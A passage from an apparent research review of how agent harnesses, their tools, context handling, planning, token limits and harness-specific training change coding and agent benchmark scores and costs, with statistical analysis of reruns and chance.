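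Ndzomga's method keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of past systems have solved, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. An evaluator could combine the two studies by using the runs this saves to test the same models in more harnesses.

### When one harness is enough

One harness can be enough to rank models that vary widely in strength. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organize scattered information, ran nine models whose average scores span 27.2 points. Each harness shifted scores by between −0.7 and +0.6 points on average, and seven of the models had scores that varied by no more than 2.3 points across harnesses. A span of 27.2 points among nine models suggests a standard deviation of about 9. Even if the model-harness effects had a standard deviation of 2 points, one harness would rank these models with a reliability of about 0.95. Bulut's variance shares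 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the models also vary widely in strength, imply a reliability of about 0.96 with unlimited tasks.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) also found a stable ranking of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 AI research tasks. The order was the same in Claude Code, in each model's native harness and in the open-source harness OpenCode. But Claude Code is Opus's native harness, so Opus was tested in only two harnesses.

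Other experiments found that model rankings changed. *When Agents Fail* reports reversals within single benchmarks, and *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 configurations, finds that rankings depend on the setting. Variation between runs can also produce apparent reversals. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last of three models in another. But when Sonnet repeated the 15 tasks in an unchanged harness, its score rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks. Many of the differences between harnesses were about that large.

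An evaluator can use a pilot to estimate how many harnesses a comparison needs. *Beyond classical metrics* explains that the evaluator must first specify which conditions the result should generalize to. The evaluator then puts the variances from the pilot into the formula and compares possible designs before paying for the full test. This step is called a decision study in generalizability theory. A pilot with ten models in three harnesses provides (10 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 18 independent comparisons for estimating the model-harness variance. With enough tasks, the standard error of that variance estimate is about a third of the estimate itself. That can be precise enough to distinguish a test that needs two harnesses from one that needs ten, provided that the pilot's models are as close in strength as those in the final comparison.

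## Experiments that swap the whole harness

Leaderboard records don't isolate the effect of changing the harness. The direct way to measure it is to run one model on the same tasks in two harnesses, but part of the difference in scores is chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared each harness swap with a rerun.

The experiment used three harnesses as their developers ship them. Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source rival, give the model long instructions and several tools for reading and editing files, and they shorten the record of the run when it grows too long. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a short prompt and a single command-line tool, and a run ends if its record outgrows the context window. Seven models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5, attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers expected to take more than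 an hour each. Four of the models also attempted 445 easier tasks. All the runs were offline so that agents couldn't look up the published fixes.

### Reruns as a control

Liu and Han counted how many tasks changed outcome between two runs, in either direction. On the 45 hard tasks, rerunning changed a median of 13% of outcomes, swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, reruns changed 6 to 8% of outcomes and harness swaps changed 7 to 8%. Most of these changes cancel out, so scores change by less than these percentages.

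A harness could still have a small, steady advantage even if switching harnesses doesn't change many more outcomes than a rerun does. If so, when two harnesses get different results on a task in both of two runs, the same harness should usually do better both times. With two Qwen models, Liu and Han found 12 such cases, and the same harness did better both times in only five. When they compared the two models within one harness, the same model did better both times in 10 of 15 cases. These counts are too small to prove much, but they suggest that most of the differences between harnesses were due to chance.

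A single run can mislead even on the larger set. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant. Over both runs, its lead was 1.8 points, which was not significant.

Liu and Han also cite *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, who ran unchanged systems on SWE-bench Verified ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. For comparison, the Chinese company Zhipu AI advertises a gain of 2.4 points for its harness over Claude Code with the same model.

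### How many tasks a comparison needs

For single runs, Liu and Han used the McNemar test, which counts only the tasks on which two harnesses disagree. In their first round of runs, two harnesses disagreed on about 14% of tasks, or six out of 45. If all six favored the same harness, the probability of a result that lopsided by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%, which is just significant. Five disagreements would be too few for significance, because the probability would be 6% even if all five favored the same harness.

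Even if one harness solved every task on which their outcomes differed, the result would be statistically significant only when there were at least six such tasks, which would happen 62% of the time. About half of all experiments this size would fail to detect a true difference of 13 points.

With 447 tasks, the same rate gives about 63 disagreements. A significant result requires a split of roughly 40 to 23, which is a gap of 17 tasks, or 3.8 points. A true difference of exactly 3.8 points would reach significance only about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Liu and Han calculate that the true difference must be about 5 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

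The larger set can also limit how big a difference could be. In eight of Liu and Han's 12 comparisons between two harnesses running the same model, the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within 5 points of zero. They had first planned a limit of 10 points and tightened it to 5 after running these tasks. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. For any one model, a difference of 2 or 3 points usually remains possible.

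### A loss with one model and a lead with another

The other four comparisons all involve OpenCode running a Qwen model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. This model sometimes reasons for so long that a response reaches the output limit of about 32,000 tokens before the model has changed any code. This happened in 52 of Claude Code's attempts, but Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, and only one attempt ended at the limit. OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue, and 34 of its attempts ended with a cut-off response. Of those 34, 33 failed.

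Excluding tasks where either harness hit a limit or had a technical fault roughly halves OpenCode's deficit, from 7.9 to 3.4 points against Claude Code and from 9.2 to 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent. This doesn't prove that the cut-offs caused the losses, because a model may reason longest on tasks it would have failed anyway.

Liu and Han therefore tried two repairs. On 73 affected tasks, raising the limit to about 131,000 tokens increased the successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts (p = 0.076). On 41 tasks, adding Claude Code's message to OpenCode raised the average success rate from 58.5% to 63.4% (p = 0.29). Both results improved, as expected, but neither improvement is statistically significant. The cut-offs probably explain part of the deficit.

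With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode did best on the hard tasks. It solved 27 of the 45 in each run, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, an average lead of 14 percentage points. Some of that lead is probably luck, because it is the largest of the 21 single-model differences on those tasks, and OpenCode led by only 1.8 points on the larger set. Still, on both sets of tasks, OpenCode's performance relative to each of the other harnesses varied across models by more than chance would explain.

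This model-harness interaction can change which model scores higher. In mini-SWE-agent, HY4-Preview solved an average of 25 hard tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 20.5. In OpenCode, HY4-Preview averaged 22.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 27. On the larger set, where the models are further apart, the four models ranked in the same order in all three harnesses. But Qwen3.8-27B's lead over Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was 8.5 points in Claude Code and only 3.5 in OpenCode.

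### Larger gaps on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much bigger harness effects. Starace preregistered the hypotheses, then ran five models in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. In the ReAct harness, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the planner-actor-rater harness, the same model takes turns planning, carrying out steps and reviewing progress. In the plan-first harness, the model writes a complete plan before it has any tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

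The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions (GAIA Level 2). It scored 84% in the planner-actor-rater harness and 56% in ReAct. These figures exclude attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's web-fetching service. The fault mostly affected the two harnesses that plan, and only 82% of Opus's attempts in the planner-actor-rater harness finished.

If the interrupted attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points. The lower figure would be correct if none of the interrupted attempts would have succeeded, and the higher one if they would have succeeded as often as the rest. Questions that need more web pages were probably more likely to trigger the fault, and they may also be harder.

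The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a browser that the model operated page by page, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. The 28 points are still a harness effect, but they can't be attributed to planning or reviewing.

Comparing the two harnesses that have identical tools isolates those features better. For Opus, the two harnesses had nearly the same estimated advantage over ReAct across both levels (1.20 and 1.29 in log odds). The choice between them mattered more for other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on Level 2 in the plan-first harness and 75.2% in the planner-actor-rater harness. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, solved only 22.6% of the easier Level 1 questions in the plan-first harness, clearly fewer than in either of the other harnesses.

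Starace had planned to let the models reason before responding but turned this off because of the cost. A harness that makes a model write a plan may help more when the model can't otherwise think ahead, so the gaps could be larger than in normal use.

Liu and Han found that turning off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered its score on the hard tasks by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. Mini-SWE-agent went from the best of the three harnesses to second. Harness effects measured without reasoning may therefore not carry over to the same model with reasoning.

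Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. With the faulty attempts left out, the gaps between the best and worst harness for Anthropic's three models were as follows:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The gap shrinks with capability on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. The shrinking gap on Level 1 may be partly a ceiling effect, since Opus scored about 83% there even in ReAct. Among the leading models from other companies, the Level 2 gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 6 for GPT-5.5. These results suggest that better models do not necessarily make the harness unimportant. However, because the tools were unequal, it is unclear how much of the Opus gap comes from a browser that suited Opus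 badly.

### Native harnesses and general-purpose agents

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether a model works best in the harness its own company built, as developers often assume. The experiment used 80 private programming tasks, with two attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and 50.0% in deepagents, a harness that works with models from any company. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in Codex and 54.4% in deepagents. For Opus, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 points worse in Anthropic's harness to 7.5 points better, so the experiment rules out only a large average effect.

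The average for Opus may also combine two opposite effects. Opus did 9.0 points worse in its native harness on the 61 tasks that required repairing existing code, and 23.7 points better on 19 programming contest problems. A contrast that large would be very unlikely if the type of task made no difference (p = 0.003). But Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the results, and 19 problems is a small sample. The task set was also unusual, because Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 tasks on which the two native systems had disagreed in an earlier round.

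Other tests also found no consistent advantage for native harnesses. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek's own harness solved 21 of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, while the three general harnesses solved between 19 and 23. On 391 of the easier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did about 2 points better in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) used a different kind of task, measuring how much models can improve a harness, and found that native harnesses did better in 10 of 20 comparisons with OpenCode and 6 of 20 with mini-SWE-agent.

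In the Harbor runs, however, OpenAI's models did clearly better in Codex than in Terminus-2, so a native harness may look good or bad depending on which harness it is compared with.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 command-line tasks. They ran each system once, and the scores for a given model differed by at most 8 points. Liu and Han report a similar result from Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 benchmark by Sun and colleagues. Scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness, again mostly from single runs.

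*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the experiment with the widest range of harnesses, found a much larger spread. It ran eight models in six general-purpose harnesses on 106 tasks, such as reading a sales table and a policy document and writing a report that follows both. Averaged over the models, the harness NanoBot scored 76.2 and OpenClaw 52.4, a gap of 23.8 points.

Yao and colleagues calculate these scores, which are not success rates, by multiplying a score for the finished work by a score for the process. A language model assigns the process score based on the record of the run, and any security violation reduces the overall score to zero. The process score accounts for little of the gap between NanoBot and OpenClaw, which scored 81.6 and 60.0 on the finished work alone.

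*MedicalHarness* reports three runs of each combination of five open models and five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounts for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between model and harness for 12%, and differences between reruns for 18%. The interaction figure includes some rerun variation, which in a design of this size would contribute about 6 of the 12 percentage points even if no harness suited some models better than others.

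On two of the four kinds of task, clinical calculation and searching long patient histories, scores differed across harnesses mostly because agents gave an answer more often in some harnesses than in others. The share of attempts with an answer varied by up to 54 percentage points across harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, the harness ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculation. Reading the resulting score as a measure of medical ability would mistake unfinished attempts for wrong answers.

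| Experiment | Models | Harnesses | Tasks | Runs per system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, hard tasks | 7 | 3 | 45 | 1 to 3 | Average differences of 0.4 to 1.5 points, up to 14 for one model |
| Liu and Han, easier tasks | 4 | 3 | 445 | 1 or 2 | 8 of 12 differences within 5 points, largest 9 |
| Starace | 5 | 3 | 139 | 3 | Gaps up to 28 points, or 23 with faulty attempts as failures |
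| Arjmandi | 2 | 2 per model | 80 | 2 | 1.25 points for and against the native harness |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | 50 | 1 | 0 to 8 points |
| Yao and colleagues | 8 | 6 | 106 | 1 | Harness averages span 23.8 points |
| *MedicalHarness* | 5 | 5 | 107 | 3 | Harness 12% of variance, interaction 12% |
| Agents' Last Exam, in Liu and Han | 1 | 5 | Not given | Mostly 1 | Harnesses span 4.9 points |

### Why the results differ

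Several of these results are differences between the best and worst harness, which chance alone can make large. Suppose six identical harnesses each attempt 100 tasks of their own, with a 50% chance of success on each. Each harness's score then has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The highest and lowest of six draws from a normal distribution are on average 2.53 standard deviations apart, so the best and worst of these identical harnesses would differ by about 13 points on average.

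The spread is smaller when all the harnesses attempt the same tasks, because a task that every run passes or every run fails adds nothing to it. If the chance of passing a task is *p*, two attempts have different outcomes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single attempt. The standard deviation of a score on *n* shared tasks is therefore √(*f* / (2*n*)), where *f* is the share of outcomes that change in a rerun. For 100 tasks and the 13% that Liu and Han measured, the standard deviation is about 2.5 points, and the scores of six identical harnesses would span about 6.5 points.

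By the same calculation, three identical harnesses on 50 tasks would span about 6 points, so chance could explain most of the spread Vats and Golev observed. Chance cannot explain the *Harness-Bench* result, because each harness's average covers 848 runs and six identical harnesses would span at most about 4 points.

The tasks explain part of the remaining disagreement. In *Harness-Bench*, scores varied most across harnesses on data analysis, file operations and software engineering, and least on office communication. In *MedicalHarness*, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for 40% of the variance when agents had to search long patient histories. These histories don't fit in the context window, so success depends on how the agent finds and keeps the relevant parts.

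But harness effects don't appear on every new kind of task. Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks, and the 90% intervals exclude a difference of more than 2 points between any two of their harnesses.

The maturity of the harnesses probably matters more. Liu and Han chose three established coding agents and tested them mainly on coding. *Harness-Bench* compares general-purpose agents that were given only the permissions they needed for its tasks, and 36% of the failed runs broke a rule about the form of the output, for example with a malformed file. Good harnesses have presumably fixed most problems of that kind, so they may perform similarly. A harness that is poorly connected to a benchmark can also score lower even if it works well in ordinary use.

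Improving an already good harness may bring smaller gains. Claude Opus 5 solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code and 35 or 36 in the current release. With so few tasks, only a large improvement would have been visible.

Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on the harness. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses, but Starace found the opposite on GAIA's harder questions. High scores leave less room for a harness to make a difference. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93 to 95% of Liu and Han's easier tasks in every harness, so those tasks couldn't have revealed a large advantage for any harness. To find out whether stronger models depend less on the harness, an evaluator would have to give each model tasks that it passes about half the time.

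For programming tasks in established harnesses, these results give a rough guide to when a score gap reflects the models. If two models ran in different harnesses and scored 3 points apart, the gap is weak evidence about the models, and a rerun might remove it. A 20-point gap would be hard to explain by the harness alone, since the largest harness effect Liu and Han found was 14 points. There is no such guide for general-purpose agents, where the harness averages in *Harness-Bench* differ by more than 14 points.

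### Cost per solved task

Two harnesses with similar success rates can still differ greatly in cost. The usual measure is cost per solved task, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, an attempt cost on average 1.95 yuan in Claude Code and 0.54 yuan in OpenCode. Over two runs, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A solved task therefore cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code, about three times the 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. If Claude Code's five extra successes were a real gain, each required about 25 yuan of additional spending.

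The difference in cost per solved task between harnesses depends on the model. Liu and Han found that with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, this cost differed by only 5% between the cheapest and most expensive harness.

Much of the cost comes from text that the harness resends at every step. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. The harness also resends the record of earlier steps, so the number of steps affects the cost too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, so mini-SWE-agent was slightly more expensive with that model even though it sends the shortest instructions.

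*A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a similar result from HarnessTax, an experiment by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the evaluation company Arena. The researchers ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and a minimal harness called Pi, with three attempts at each of 60 tasks. Changing the harness shifted success rates by only a few percentage points but multiplied the cost.

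More activity didn't bring better results on GAIA either. Across Starace's five models, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt at the harder questions, compared with about six for the plan-first harness.

Harnesses count tokens differently, so comparisons of token use need care. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but they took the two totals from different kinds of records. With the Qwen model, Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn. That is less than the instructions and task description that even mini-SWE-agent sends at every step in Liu and Han's runs, so Goose's total probably omits most of the text it sends repeatedly. OpenCode and OpenHands, whose totals come from the same kind of record, differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

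Arjmandi discovered an error of this sort after releasing the first version of the study. The software that recorded usage had counted cached tokens twice for deepagents. After the correction, deepagents cost about 1.2 times as much per solved task as Codex with GPT-5.5, and 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as Anthropic's harness with Opus 4.8. The Opus figure is still uncertain because 58 attempts have no usage record. The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness the missing cost belongs to.

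A limit on output tokens can turn a difference in token use into a difference in scores. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses solved about 83% of the tasks. Liu and Han then recalculated the scores, counting every attempt that produced more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. A real limit might have had a smaller effect if the agents had known about it and used fewer tokens. But an evaluator who set such a limit and tested two equally able models, one in Claude Code and the other in mini-SWE-agent, could easily conclude that the model in Claude Code was much better.

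## Experiments that change one part of the harness

Swapping one whole harness for another changes many things at once. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding harnesses and compared them on 12 dimensions. The number of tools the model can call ranges from none in Aider, where the user decides which files to look at, to 37 in Moatless Tools. Rombaut also counted seven ways of shortening a record that has grown too long. The control loops differ too. Agentless takes the model through a fixed series of steps, seven of the harnesses rely mainly on the ReAct loop, and Moatless Tools can search a tree of possible repairs. Eleven of the 13 harnesses combine several such patterns.

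Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, found a similarly wide range in eleven systems, four of them made by commercial model developers. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and one command-line tool, while Claude Code has 43 tools. To learn which of these differences matter, researchers have to change one part of the harness and keep the rest the same, though in practice they often change a few things together.

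### Context and memory

Shortening the record of a run lets the agent keep working, at the risk of removing something the model needs.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested two settings of one harness with the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In the control setting, the model saw the full record at every step, and the run ended when the record no longer fit. In the other setting, the harness started shortening old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It kept the newest four in full and only the beginning and end of longer, older ones. It also told the model to change approach when it kept repeating a failing command, and it corrected a few predictable mistakes in commands. The model attempted the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with three window sizes:

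| Context window (tokens) | Solved with the full record | Solved with the changed policy |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

With the smallest window, 34 tasks succeeded only under the changed policy and five only under the control. The pattern was the same on 316 SWE-bench Pro tasks, where the control solved 31 and the changed policy 72 in a tight window, but 101 and 99 in the wide one. On a third benchmark, FeatureBench, almost no run solved a whole task. But even in the wide window, patches fixed an average of 24% of the required tests under the control and 31% under the changed policy. That gap is less certain, because Lewis compared an earlier version of the changed policy with a later version of the control.

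A window of 20,480 tokens is very small by current standards. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions alone would fill about four-fifths of it. Runs under the changed policy also had about twice as many model turns, because the control runs often stopped early. The 29 extra solutions therefore come mostly from letting the model keep working, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the shortening from that of the warnings about repeated commands.

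Lewis then ran three more models in the smallest window without adjusting the policy. The number of tasks solved rose from 22 to 53 for Devstral, from 32 to 54 for Qwen3.8, and from 16 to 25 for Nemotron. The ranking of the four models stayed the same, but Qwen3.8's lead over Devstral shrank from ten tasks to one.

Poor context management can also reverse a ranking of models. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a harness with separately adjustable parts to run four open models, once per task. With a window of 32,000 tokens and no shortening of the context, 79% of runs on SWE-bench Verified overflowed the window. The largest Nemotron-3 model (550 billion parameters) solved 6.4% of the tasks, while the smallest (30 billion) solved 9.4%. When the harness deleted old tool results and summarized what was left, the large model solved 55.6%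 and the small one 21.2%. The large model tends to have longer runs, so it probably hit the limit more often before it had finished.

Averaged over the four models, shortening the record added 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window and only 2.7 with a 128,000-token window. The method of shortening mattered much less. Giving models a tool for retrieving deleted results made no difference on average, and they seldom used it.

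Some harnesses also carry over information from earlier sessions. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested the effect of this in a simulated bank, where four open models handled 156 customer cases under rules adapted from European law. Adding eighty harmless entries of customer history to the prompt raised the share of cases with a rule violation from 9.6% to 11.1%, a small increase that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02).

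### Tools

A command line lets the model do almost anything, often several things in one step, but the model has to write correct commands. Specialized tools for reading, searching and editing files are easier to call but allow fewer actions. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) describes the same trade-off for office agents, where a fixed list of tools also limits the agent to actions its operator has approved.

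Fan and colleagues compared a full set of tools with the command line alone. They also tested the full set without the harness's planning component. These are the success rates on SWE-bench Verified with a 128,000-token window:

| Model | Full tools and planning | Command line only | No planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 46.6% |
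| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 69.0% |

Mistral's model scores 23.2 points lower without the specialized tools, while the largest Nemotron scores 3.6 points higher. Mistral's model leads Nemotron by 2.8 points with the full tools but trails it by 24.0 with the command line alone. The gap between the models therefore changes by 26.8 points (the interaction contrast), so the choice between these two interfaces for a reference harness would largely determine which model looked better.

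Which tools work better also depends on the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where most of the work happens on the command line anyway, Mistral's model scored 6.7 points higher without the specialized tools, although a difference that size on 89 tasks could be due to chance.

A third of the Mistral model's command-line runs on SWE-bench Verified ended before it had edited any file, compared with 1% when it had the full tools. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of the smallest Nemotron's command-line runs ended after it called tools that the harness didn't offer. Fan and colleagues attribute those calls to habits the model picked up in training.

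The specialized tools came with their own instructions, a check that the model had read a file before editing it, and automatic error reports after each edit. The 23.2-point difference is therefore the effect of removing the tools and these features together.

### Planning and review

In the same harness, the planning component prompts the model to write a plan before its first action and shows it the current plan at every turn. Planning nearly doubled the smallest Nemotron's success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the share of that model's runs that ended without an edit from 69% to 28%. The other three models did slightly worse with planning, by amounts that could be chance, but it cut costs by about 30% for the two strongest. Planning narrowed the gap between the largest and smallest Nemotron from 54.2 points to 40.6.

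The value of a plan depends on which model writes it. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, in Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 42.8% of the tasks without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan, and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The planner could explore the code for up to 500 turns first, so its plan supplied information as well as advice. The 9.6-point gain over the small model's own plan is partly due to Sonnet's plan, yet a leaderboard would probably list the score under the small model's name. Users can also mix models without noticing, because Claude Code may route some internal calls to other models unless the user specifies one model for all calls.

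A harness can also check the model's work. In one version of Huyut's bank, a second copy of the same model approved or blocked every message to the customer and every action that would change an account. Violations fell from 9.6% of cases to 6.4%, and the agent did not refuse more permitted requests. But on the rule that customers may withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, the agents handled 66.7% of cases correctly with or without the reviewer. The reviewer probably miscounted days in the same way as the agent.

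Another version removed the bank's manual from the prompt, so the model had to search for the relevant rules. Violations rose to 11.5%, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Violations were more common when the search missed the relevant section (17%) than when the search found it (10%).

Across the five versions of the harness, the share of cases handled correctly varied by 11.5 percentage points for one model and by only 1.9 for another. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ranked first of the four models in the version with the reviewer and last in the version where it had to search for the rules. The overall test for an interaction between model and harness gave p = 0.07, so Huyut presents this as a warning about testing in a single harness rather than a firm result.

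### Prompts and budgets

Changing the wording of instructions seems to matter less than changing tools or context. According to Rombaut, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that telling agents to write tests, or not to, changed success rates by at most 2.6 points. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) improved a harness automatically, then tested which changes had helped. Barbaste and colleagues report that the gain came from tools, long-term memory and code that runs between the model's steps, and that the new system prompt produced no gain by itself. The distinction between instructions and other parts of the harness isn't sharp, though, since Fan and colleagues' planning component consists largely of instructions.

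Limits on time or tokens can also lower a score. Some are part of the harness, such as the limit that cut off responses in OpenCode, and others come from the machine running the test. In the tight-window experiment, the context window limited how long the control could work. Lewis proposes varying only the time allowed, with several runs at each limit, to separate tasks that need more time from tasks that need more context.

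Using more computation doesn't necessarily raise an agent's success rate. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran one fixed model in 35 successive releases of the harness Qwen Code, with two attempts at each of 50 tasks. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. Success rates ranged from 23% to 39%, peaked early, and showed no significant trend.

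Chance could explain much of that range. The two attempts at a task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time, which implies that the scores of 35 identical releases would span about 10 points. Ben Sghaier and colleagues single out a rise from 27% to 34% between two releases and suggest that a five-line change to the model's sampling settings may have contributed. But rerun variation alone would produce one or two changes of that size in 34 comparisons between successive releases.

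The changes in cost are easier to trace. One release rewrote the search tools and the handling of tool output, and token use rose by 52% while the success rate stayed at 26%. Someone comparing a model's cost before and after that update could easily have attributed the increase to the model.

### Training a model inside a harness

The smallest Nemotron called tools that were missing from its harness, which suggests that harnesses suit some models better than others partly because developers train models inside particular harnesses. They train a model to imitate records of successful runs, so along with the general skill it learns that harness's tool names, message formats and way of dividing up the work.

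Thangarajah and colleagues tested open models in four harnesses, before and after such training. The Nebius model below and SWE-Lego were both trained on runs in OpenHands.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius's trained version | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
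| SWE-Lego's trained version | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

The Nebius model scores 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. Its training added 24.5 points in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego's model fails in OpenCode simply because OpenCode can't parse the format of its tool calls, and it scores lower there than it did before training.

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the drops to the training, but the table only partly supports this explanation. Without that training, Qwen3-32B's score still varies by 21 points across the harnesses, and SWE-Lego's training helped more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. The OpenHands scores of the two trained models come from other teams, who may have used different settings.

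Their own training experiment is better evidence, because they ran every test themselves. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful runs in Claude Code. Its success rate rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. The model scored higher in OpenCode than in Claude Code before training (46.0% against 42.8%) but lower afterwards (47.6% against 52.8%). If scores varied between reruns as much as Liu and Han measured, that variation would seldom produce a shift that large on 500 tasks.

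*CoTrace* (2026) describes a model and a harness that were developed together. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, one version of the model solved 24.7% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 35.0% in the harness developed with it. Runs that ended without a proposed repair fell from 155 to 64.

Laboratories differ in how far they acknowledge that a model can be overfitted to one harness. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), warns that such a model may do much worse in another harness, and says that DeepSeek's own model transfers well across several. Liu and Han's results on easier coding tasks mostly support this, since the model scored about the same in three harnesses. Thangarajah and colleagues say that the Qwen3-Coder-Next technical report gives scores in several harnesses and finds limited transfer between them. Ben Sghaier and colleagues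 say only that Claude's developer "reportedly" optimizes the model for particular harnesses.

Such training could explain why OpenAI's models gained so much from Codex in the Harbor runs. It also makes it harder to choose a reference harness. Testing a model in an unfamiliar harness may understate what it can do, because a skill it shows only with familiar tools is still stored in its weights. But its results in its native harness may overstate how well it will perform for a customer who uses another one.

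### Automatic search for better harnesses

If a program can find a much better harness for an unchanged model, scores in existing harnesses understate what the model can do. *Meta-Harness* uses Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to search for such a harness. The agent reads the code, scores and run records of every harness tried so far, then writes and tests new ones. A typical search covers about 60 harnesses.

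On text classification, the search raised GPT-OSS-120B's average accuracy from 40.9% with the best earlier harness to 48.6%, measured on test questions the search had not used. Most of the gain came from one of three datasets, in which the model predicts criminal charges. On 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems, a single harness added an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search. The mathematics result is especially informative, because a harness tuned to one model's quirks probably wouldn't help five others.

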